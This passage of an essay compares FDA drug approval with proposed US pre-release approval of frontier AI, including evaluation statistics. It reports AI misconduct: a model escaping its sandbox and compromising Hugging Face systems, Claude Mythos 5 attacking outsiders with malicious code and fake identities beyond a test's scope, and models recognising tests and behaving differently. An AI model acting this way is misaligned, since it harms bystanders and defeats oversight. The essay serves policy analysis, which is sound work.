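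The higher figure is doubtful. Another beta blocker, propranolol, had been on the American market since 1968, and doctors could legally have prescribed it after a heart attack, though many were reluctant to use drugs for purposes the FDA hadn't approved. The pharmacologist William Wardell had earlier estimated that practolol, a third beta blocker, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdomens, and Gieringer's own list of drug disasters includes about 1,000 claims from British users. If the FDA had approved practolol on the early evidence, the drug might have saved many heart patients and injured others.

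Gieringer compared the deaths from delay with the worst drug accidents since 1950, most of which had happened abroad. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 people, and he estimated that it would have harmed another 10,000 to 19,000 if the FDA had approved it. By his figures, delaying every new drug by a year could lead to more deaths in a decade than a disaster of that size. The comparison leaves out dangerous drugs that companies never tried to sell because they expected the FDA to reject them. Nobody can count the people those drugs would have hurt or identify the patients who died waiting for a good drug.

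Thalidomide is also an exception to the assumption that delay doesn't reduce harm. Thirteen of 22 later animal experiments failed to reproduce the birth defects, so more laboratory tests might well have missed the danger. The FDA was still holding up the application when reports of deformed babies arrived from Europe. The wait protected Americans, but only because other countries had let people take the drug. Wardell and Lasagna argue in *Regulation and Drug Development* that even the stricter rules of 1962 would not have prevented such a disaster.

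FDA officials may wait too long to approve drugs because the harm from a bad approval is easier to see than the harm from a delay. The victims of a dangerous drug can be identified, and their families can go to Congress. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* emphasizes that people who die while a good drug is held up usually never learn that it might have saved them. An AI authority would face much the same pressure to delay, although software companies that found a model useful for repairing security flaws would presumably complain loudly about losing it.

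### How strict the test should be

A drug trial can err by passing a drug that doesn't work or by failing one that does. The FDA conventionally limits the chance of the first error to 2.5 percent, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked what limit would minimize the total expected harm to patients.

A 2015 working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo scores the harm from each kind of error in drug approval. Approving an ineffective drug exposes patients to side effects, which they scored at 0.07 on a scale where 1 is death. Rejecting an effective one leaves patients with the disease, whose score depends on how many people it kills or disables. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They also counted the harm of a longer trial, because each additional participant delays the drug for everyone else. They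 assumed that a drug entering a trial had an even chance of working.

In the published version, the best limit for pancreatic cancer was 23.9 to 27.8 percent, about ten times the FDA's usual 2.5 percent. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, which is stricter than the FDA's. The working paper examined 25 deadly diseases and found a best limit above 2.5 percent for 20 of them. So the FDA looks too strict for most of these diseases and too lenient for a few.

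The exact percentages depend heavily on the assumptions, particularly the use of the same side-effect score for every drug. The calculation also leaves out any loss of confidence in the FDA if a quarter of useless cancer drugs passed their trials. But the general point, that the standard should depend on what people lose by waiting, doesn't rely on the exact scores. The FDA has since issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with earlier evidence, and *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026) comments on the draft.

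An authority that approves AI models might have reason to set different standards for different users. It might accept more doubt about a model for hospital cybersecurity teams than about the same model for the general public, because the hospitals have more to lose from waiting and fewer people could misuse it.

### Approval and trust

The evidence so far is mainly about the burden approval places on companies that want to sell. Carpenter has also argued that approval can help a market by making people willing to try new products. His arguments include a 2010 mathematical model developed with Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff.

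Patients can't tell a good new drug from a bad one by looking at it. Suppose that 60 of every 100 new drugs work and are worth 10 each to a patient, while the other 40 are harmful and worth −20 each. The average new drug is worth 6 − 8 = −2, so a sensible patient avoids all of them, including the good ones. If a regulator removes 30 of the 40 bad drugs, the average value of the rest rises to about 5.7 and patients start buying. Companies with good drugs therefore gain from a rule they might have opposed.

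The American figures don't clearly show this effect. Peltzman found that each important new drug captured about 0.1 percent of prescriptions both before and after the amendments. According to Grabowski and colleagues, average annual sales of a new drug in its first three years rose from $1.7 million in 1957–61 to $3.2 million in 1967–71, but the whole market was growing, so the rise may not reflect greater confidence. These figures aren't a proper test of Carpenter's argument, because the FDA had been reviewing drugs for safety since 1938 and patients already had some reason to trust them. Despite his criticism, Gieringer accepted that a careful review might help a drug reach more patients once it was on sale.

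Carpenter describes a second benefit, which comes from the FDA's repeated dealings with the same companies. Drug companies earn most of their profits from their newest products, so a company that misleads the FDA about one drug puts its future approvals at risk. Frontier developers release new models far more often than drug companies release new drugs, which would give an AI authority even more of this influence. Developers would also have good reason to learn exactly what the authority's tests measure and to train their models to pass them.

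## Proposals to approve AI models before release

Calls to regulate frontier AI the way the FDA regulates drugs reached Congress in 2023. By December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models: the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. OpenAI and the head of Anthropic had also published their own plans.

### From the 2023 hearings to the 2026 bills

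In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above some level of capability and revoke the license of any company that broke the agency's safety standards. At the same hearing the psychologist Gary Marcus suggested a safety review like the FDA's before a model went into wide use. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

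Anderljung and colleagues published their paper two months later, proposing safety standards, a register of frontier models and an authority with powers to enforce the standards. The strictest enforcement they considered was requiring a license to release a model, or even to train one, and they warned that licensing could protect established companies from competition. In September the two senators who led the subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, outlined a law under which an independent body would license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. To get a license, a company would have to test its models before deployment, manage their risks and report incidents.

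A licensed company could release ordinary models without separate approval for each, whereas a model-approval system would assess every model, much as every new plane needs an airworthiness certificate. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed a model-approval scheme for only the largest AI projects. A developer would need consent before a large training run and again before deployment, and the authority would continue to monitor the model afterwards. Salvador acknowledged difficulties including companies that deploy without permission and the lack of reliable experiments.

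A 2024 Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have created that office within the Commerce Department. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the idea in 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the act would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before selling them. The department would use the results to write a plan for Congress, which would have to recommend certification procedures and licensing requirements, according to the bill's text on congress.wiki.

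Neither bill became law. According to CSIS, the federal government had by then grown worried about overregulation and was opposing even the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI.

In July 2026 an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped from a *sandbox*, a sealed-off testing environment, and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to the newsletter The Framework (2026). Days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and to impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In October Maria Cantwell,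 the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

### Where to put the gate

A government can require developers to get its approval before they train a model, use it internally, release it to a limited group or release it generally. Requiring approval earlier can prevent more harm, but the government then knows less about the model when it decides.

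Before training, an authority would have no model to test, only the developer's plans, the amount of compute and the results from earlier models. It could check that the developer had good security and a way to stop the training run, but it would have to guess at the model's abilities, and it would delay many models that turned out to be harmless. The advantage of reviewing at this stage is that the model does not yet exist and so cannot cause harm.

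Requiring approval before internal use would mean assessing a model when it is finished enough to test but only its developer has it. From this point on, thieves could steal the model's weights, and the company may be using it to write software, run experiments and help build its successor. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for independent evaluation of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally", and complained that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

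Approval at general release would have come late for the first models of Anthropic's Mythos class, because the company's staff began using one 15 weeks before the public release. Refusing approval at that point would have protected the public from misuse by ordinary customers, but not from anything that happened earlier.

Limited release is a reasonable stage for a second check, because the authority can see how real users fare with the model while there are few of them and the developer can still withdraw their access. An open-weight model has no such stage, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

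Even requiring approval before internal use might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the model escaped during testing. If evaluators have to test a model before the company may use it, the tests have to be safe too. Drug law addresses a similar problem by letting the FDA object before human trials start. The AI equivalent would be a rule about the test sandbox, covering whether it has any internet connection, who monitors the model, and how quickly they can shut it down.

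### Four designs

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It comes closest to FDA-style approval. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department must approve an advanced model before its developer can release it. Private bodies called independent verification organizations would test the models and examine the developers. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard and said that only legislation could make every company accept them.

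The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), developers would also have to maintain safety frameworks and report incidents, and would face civil penalties for violations. The draft would also create a separate emergency power to stop a model in cases of "serious and immediate danger".

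Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or what goes into building them, and require a given level of human oversight. They read this as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. This is closer to limiting the pace of a whole company's development than to approving a product, and the FDA has no similar power.

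OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 is much weaker than what Altman asked for in 2023. CAISI would have to evaluate a frontier model before release but could not block it, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the requirement's force would depend on CAISI having enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Private assessors would do further testing, and a developer would remain liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for following the rules. The institute thinks this liability would attach consequences to the other duties, but notes that the blueprint states it only as a principle.

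An evaluation without a veto isn't approval by Carpenter's definition. It is even weaker than the 1938 drug law, which let the FDA reject a drug. But it could still matter. If CAISI found that a model could shut down a hospital's network and the developer released it anyway, the developer would struggle to persuade a jury that it had been careful.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the fourth design on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government control over the pace of frontier development, including a power to block risky training. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

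| Proposal | When the check comes | Who tests | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | before release | independent verification organizations | withhold the approval a developer needs for release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | before internal use and before release | government evaluators inside the company | block a release, halt a model in an emergency, limit the growth of capabilities |
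| OpenAI's blueprint | before release | CAISI and private assessors | evaluate the model, but not block it |
| Amodei's plan | before risky training, at release, and before a much stronger model helps build the next | outside testers and evaluators inside the company | block training, enforce a waiting period |

Amodei's speed limit, the newest idea in the table, would make a company that had built a much stronger model wait before using it to develop the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the law and that Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. If each model could build its successor almost instantly, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 90-day wait four. If each generation takes a year to build anyway, even a 90-day wait adds only a quarter to that. The rule would therefore have little effect at today's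 speeds and a large effect if AI made development very fast, which is the situation people worry about. Companies could keep working with their older models during the wait, so the rule would slow development by less than these figures suggest.

The plan is also much stricter than the bill Anthropic was offering Congress six weeks earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company's confidential draft would have let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Registered evaluators, whom developers could pay, would have had 72 hours to report such a danger to the Commerce Department.

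The main problem with Anthropic's draft bill is the word "imminent". If someone used a model to learn how to make a pathogen, there might be no deaths for a year, and the developer could argue that the risk was real but not imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought the draft arguably made a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. That seems right, since in June the government had cut off foreign access to Mythos and Fable under export law without having to show an imminent risk. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

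Some critics think the November plan is still too mild. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If Lifland is right about how long safety research needs, no domestic approval rule is enough to make the risk very small, however well Congress designs it.

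### One model under two bills

A hypothetical developer finishes training a model called Heron on March 1. Heron is very good at finding flaws in the software that runs water plants. The developer wants its staff to start using Heron on March 8, mostly to write code and plan experiments for the next model, and wants to start selling Heron on June 1.

Under MONITOR, the developer needs approval by June 1. In April a verification organization gives Heron a replica of a water plant's control network, and Heron takes it over in an afternoon. The regulator therefore refuses approval. The developer can train Heron to decline requests to attack such networks and apply again, or ask to sell it only to water utilities and security firms, if the regulator is willing to approve a narrower release. The refusal keeps Heron from customers, but because the requirement applies at release, it doesn't stop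 staff from using the model or a thief from stealing the weights, which stay on the company's computers. If Heron had broken out of its sandbox on March 20, the developer would not yet have applied for approval.

Under SAFE, government evaluators would run the water-plant test before March 8. If Heron did not meet the government's standards, the developer would presumably have to fix it before the staff could use it. CAISI could also require people to review Heron's experiments, since Heron would be working on its own successor. If Heron still broke into a real utility's computers, the government could use the emergency power to stop it, and the draft would make the developer liable to the utility even though nobody had told Heron to do it.

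SAFE covers more of Heron's lifecycle than MONITOR does, but it requires more work from evaluators. By June, Heron will have changed slightly from the model they tested in March, so they have to test it again. They also need to be inside every covered company all year, even when it has nothing to release. Under MONITOR, private testers can work on one application at a time, and the developer knows what it has to pass and when.

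The larger problem with SAFE is timing. Hashim and colleagues report that the emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given ability halved every eight months in the years up to 2023. If that rate still holds, the compute needed would fall almost fivefold in 18 months. A developer could train several successors to Heron before the evaluators started work.

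### Whether approval suits AI

Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* lists other ways FDA-style approval fits AI poorly, besides the problem of defining the product. One is deep uncertainty. Drug reviewers can often quantify a danger because they have seen similar drugs in thousands of patients. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how likely one is, and in the worked example of product approval above, everything seemed to depend on the probability *p* that a product is harmful.

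A good test makes *p* matter much less. With the same figures, approving at once is worth 20 − 520*p*, while testing for three months with the test that catches 90 percent of harmful products is worth about 16.2 − 66.2*p*. Testing is therefore the best choice whenever *p* is between about 0.8 and 24 percent, so officials who disagreed widely about the danger could still agree to test. With the test that catches only 30 percent, the range shrinks to between 2.5 and 4.4 percent. Uncertainty about the test therefore damages an approval system much more than uncertainty about the model does.

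The more serious objection is therefore that AI has no agreed experiment equivalent to a phase 3 trial. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* concludes that private verifiers should develop the missing tests, which it compares to crash tests for cars, while CAISI decides how much risk is acceptable. One reply to the objection is that drug approval began in much the same condition, and the law created the demand for a method. Congress required "adequate and well-controlled" trials in 1962, and the FDA did not specify what that meant until about 1970. But in those years the FDA refused or delayed drugs under standards it had not yet defined, and an AI authority that did the same would delay every important model across several generations.

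The third poor fit is that risk spreads from one AI system to others. A blood pressure pill mostly harms the person who takes it, while a model can harm people who have never heard of it. Two models that are harmless separately may also be dangerous together, if one finds a flaw and the other writes the program to exploit it. Reviewing models one at a time would miss this, and reviewing every combination is impractical because 10 models make 45 pairs and 50 make 1,225. Antibiotics pose a similar problem, since each new one can breed resistance that harms other patients, and the FDA's review of single drugs doesn't handle that especially well either. The best an AI authority could do is probably to test each model with the tools and other models that an attacker would be most likely to use. Liability to third parties, as in SAFE, would cover some of the harms that this testing missed.

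The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes new restrictions on technology, would not regulate the model itself. *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (2023) argues for regulating performance instead of process, and sectors instead of technologies. This argument has merit, because whether a model is safe enough depends on how it is used. The FDA already reviews software that reads X-rays, and bank regulators know far more about lending than a general AI authority would. An authority that approved models would have to anticipate every use, and would tend to hold back many good uses because of a few bad ones.

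Sector regulators oversee organizations such as hospitals and banks, but none oversees a person who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen, and that person won't apply for permission. For dangers of this kind, the developer is the last party in the chain that a government can easily find. This is an argument for a narrow review before release, limited to a handful of catastrophic risks, with other risks left to the agencies that already handle them.

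The AI Now Institute, which is usually critical of large technology companies, makes a different case for requiring approval before release. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), it emphasizes that drug approval produces information. Companies run trials because they can't sell drugs without them, and doctors, patients and rival researchers learn things that nobody would otherwise have paid to find out. Once a product is on sale, its maker has much less reason to look for problems. An AI developer knows more than anyone else about its model's failures, and it has a reason to share them if a regulator can block the release. A law that only required publication might produce some of the same information, but the company would decide how thoroughly to test.

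### Protection for large companies

A pre-release review costs about the same for large and small developers. If it cost $20 million in staff time, computing and fees, it would take 0.2 percent of the AI budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year, but 10 percent for a challenger that spends $200 million. Delay also hurts the challenger more, because a large company can keep selling last year's model while it waits, but the challenger may have nothing else to sell.

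Large companies also help to write the rules, and Anthropic's October draft suggests that they won't always ask for strict ones. Ideally, an established company would face tests that are expensive enough to keep out rivals but nearly impossible to fail, so that the government could rarely block its releases.

Supporters of approval can reply that very few challengers would have to apply. Developers above the usual thresholds already spend so much on training that a $20 million review would be a small part of their costs. The government could also pay for the review, or waive the fee for a first application, as the FDA can for small drug companies. These replies address the concern about fees better than the one about delay. An authority could promise newcomers an equally early place in the queue, but they would still have no older product to sell while they waited.

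### Finding people to do the work

If five developers each released a major model every two months, an approval authority would receive 30 applications a year. If each review took six weeks, three or four would be under way at any time. With 15 specialists on each review, the authority would need about 50 people who understand frontier models well enough to catch what the developer missed. It would have to compete for them with the developers, which offer far higher salaries.

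CAISI would start with a small budget. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts it at about a tenth of its British counterpart's and calls the center's funding precarious, though it also credits the center with consistently rigorous evaluations. A draft federal bill would have raised the budget to $100 million a year. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought that sum would comfortably exceed the expected costs, and called government technical expertise a logical step now that officials were testing models. If the center spent all $100 million on thirty reviews, it would have about $3.3 million for each.

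MONITOR gets around the shortage by leaving the tests to private bodies, which can pay more and hire faster. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that this is an advantage. It argues that with roughly five frontier developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a market of private assessors that doesn't exist yet. A regulator that can't test a model also can't easily tell whether a private tester did so properly, so the government needs a good number of experts in either case. Money is probably a smaller problem than keeping the 50 specialists long enough to learn each company's systems and getting Congress to continue funding them in years when nothing goes wrong.

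### Approval and free speech

American courts are much more suspicious of rules that require permission before someone speaks, known as *prior restraint*, than of penalties afterwards. Whether requiring approval before a model's release counts as prior restraint depends on whether the model is speech.

The closest precedents are about computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government required an export license. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges held that the program's source code was speech and that the license requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling is not binding precedent. Two years later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another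 appeals court agreed that code was speech but upheld a judge's ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court applied a less demanding test because the ban was aimed at what the program did.

A developer would say that a model is speech, because programmers write code to be read as well as run, researchers study published weights, and a chatbot produces only words. The government would answer that nobody can read ideas in a trillion numbers, and that it was objecting to a tool that breaks into networks. The government's case looks strong against a company that sells access to a hacking agent and weaker against a researcher who publishes weights for others to study. It would be very weak if the authority refused a model because of its answers about politics.

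An approval law would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it had written criteria, a short deadline and a fast appeal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a board that licensed films, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, to go to court itself and to carry the burden of proof. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that those requirements don't apply to permit rules that ignore content, but such rules still need standards clear enough for a judge to apply. Written criteria, a deadline and an appeal would also make it harder for an official to delay a company's release for political reasons.

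However, an agency with too few reviewers might be unable to test a model before a short deadline. It would then have to allow the model's release untested, as in OpenAI's blueprint, or refuse it and defend that decision in court without evidence.

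## What tests before release can show

Even with enough reviewers, an approval authority's decisions could be no better than its evidence. For a frontier model, that evidence would probably include tests of its abilities, behavior and safeguards, studies of how much it helps real people, and a written argument that combines the results.

A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do. Testers give the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and score the results, often without the model's usual safeguards. A success is stronger evidence than a failure, because a model that failed might have succeeded with a better tool or clearer instructions. Tasks can also become too easy to show the limit of a model's abilities. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's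 abilities. METR (2026) reported that it couldn't set a limit without developing more hard tasks. It relied partly on trends from earlier models to judge that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

An *alignment evaluation* tests whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls this a much harder scientific problem than testing what a model can do. A single success proves an ability, but testers have to sample the situations a model will meet to learn how it tends to behave.

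People testing a model's safeguards try to get forbidden help from it. They also need to count the harmless requests it refuses, since a safeguard that blocked everything would pass the first test. When the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 trigger, an older model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts this at under 5 percent of sessions and acknowledges that some of the requests that trigger the safeguards would be harmless.

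A *safety case* is a structured argument that the risk from a model is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has this form. Its argument about models that act against their makers' intentions rests on eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Four narrower claims support it, including one about experience with earlier models. Other claims concern how far the company's precautions would limit the harm from a misaligned model.

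This format lets a reviewer challenge one claim and see which others fail with it. If a conclusion needs five independent claims and each is 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77 percent. Backup claims lower the risk. If there is a 5 percent chance that a model is misaligned and a 20 percent chance that the controls then fail, the risk is 1 percent. That multiplication is wrong if a single mistake could undermine both claims. Anthropic says, among other limitations, that models may have stronger hidden abilities and may recognize tests more often than it believes. Either mistake could weaken several claims at once.

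### From a score to a decision

To turn a test result into a decision, an authority needs a *risk threshold*, a level of ability at which particular precautions become compulsory. Anthropic's safety framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower one, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

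Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two sets of safeguards. In their *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It therefore released Fable 5.1 to the public with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5 and gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1. Three weeks later, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reached the same verdict about that model, largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2.

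It is less clear what result would have changed the verdict. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, expert teams used the model on difficult scientific problems. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. An approval authority should set that number before testing starts, because anyone who sets the passing score afterwards can choose one the model has already met.

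Even a numerical threshold can leave doubt about whether a developer has crossed it. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI. By early November, according to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI had accelerated research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. When an estimate's range includes the threshold, the rules have to specify whether the developer or the public bears the risk of that uncertainty.

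### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose a model fails dangerously with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95 percent standard, the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*, so

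*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that rate would mean 100,000 failures a day. The true number might be zero, but the tests can't rule out 100,000. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, testers would need 300 million trials without a failure. If each trial took ten minutes, 10,000 copies of the model running day and night would need about seven months, much longer than the ten weeks between Anthropic's releases of Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2.

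The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 trials are small variations on 30 situations, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, and the bound is then about 10 percent. The trials must resemble real use, too. An attacker looks for a request that works and then repeats it, rather than picking requests at random.

Whether a given bound is low enough depends on the kind of failure. A failure rate of 0.1 percent might be tolerable for bad tax advice, but not for help with a pathogen. Testers can find more of the worst failures in fewer trials by searching where those failures seem most likely, as an attacker would. If they find none, though, the 3/*n* bound no longer applies to the failure rate in ordinary use.

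### From written tests to a laboratory

Frontier models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a beginner with a chatbot can do an expert's work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety filters.

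For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

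The trial is good evidence that scores on written tests overstated how much those models could help beginners, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 and 40.4 percent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also old now, so the trial can't confirm or refute Anthropic's judgment that its 2026 models have reached CB-1.

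An authority could not wait for a trial like this before every release, since the results came out six months after the last session. But it could sponsor one every year or so and use the results to decide how much to trust cheaper tests.

### Claude Mythos 5 in a British test

UK AISI ran Mythos 5 in a hacking exercise in late July 2026, more than six weeks after cyber defenders had started using it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on challenges such as finding protected data on a simulated network. The institute gave the models access to the open internet and turned off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities.

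According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and contained the incident within about an hour. In some runs, faulty instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve legitimately, but the model also went out of bounds in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

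The failure occurred in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, so revealing it did not require millions of trials. At that rate, 20 runs of the same exercise would have had about a 99 percent chance of showing it at least once. But UK AISI had not anticipated behavior this severe, and running many trials does not help if none of them resembles the situation in which the model misbehaves.

In October the institute's researchers published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which resumed the model's work from just before the attack, this time with every outside response simulated. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out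 of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 additions, so an interview alone would have falsely reassured a reviewer. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The researchers then built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. With one run of each challenge, a model with no failures in the test could still have a true failure rate of 3 percent.

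The two models with clean records also differed in their written reasons for stopping. Opus 5.5's were mostly harm or the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might overcome those obstacles, so a reviewer should read the models' reasoning as well as their scores. The reasoning isn't fully reliable evidence either, since it comes from the model under test.

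### Models that recognize tests

Newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5 on the simulated challenges, but they also recognized the challenges as alignment tests much more often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in such a test in its reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from models behaving well because they recognized the test.

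Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that treats its surroundings as fake might attack a target it would leave alone on the real internet.

Anthropic checks both the model's written reasoning and its internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test. By this measure, awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

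If models can recognize tests, the evidence from those tests could be slightly or much weaker. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, so that only the other trials provide evidence. If it recognizes 43 percent of 3,000 clean trials, 1,710 remain and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1 to about 0.18 percent. If it recognizes 95 percent, 150 remain and the bound is 2 percent. More seriously, models may recognize the most dangerous situations most easily, because testers have to invent them. The reviewer would then have almost no evidence about catastrophes, despite having plenty about ordinary work. An authority could reasonably require developers to measure both how often models recognize tests and how much this changes their behavior.

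### Ten business days

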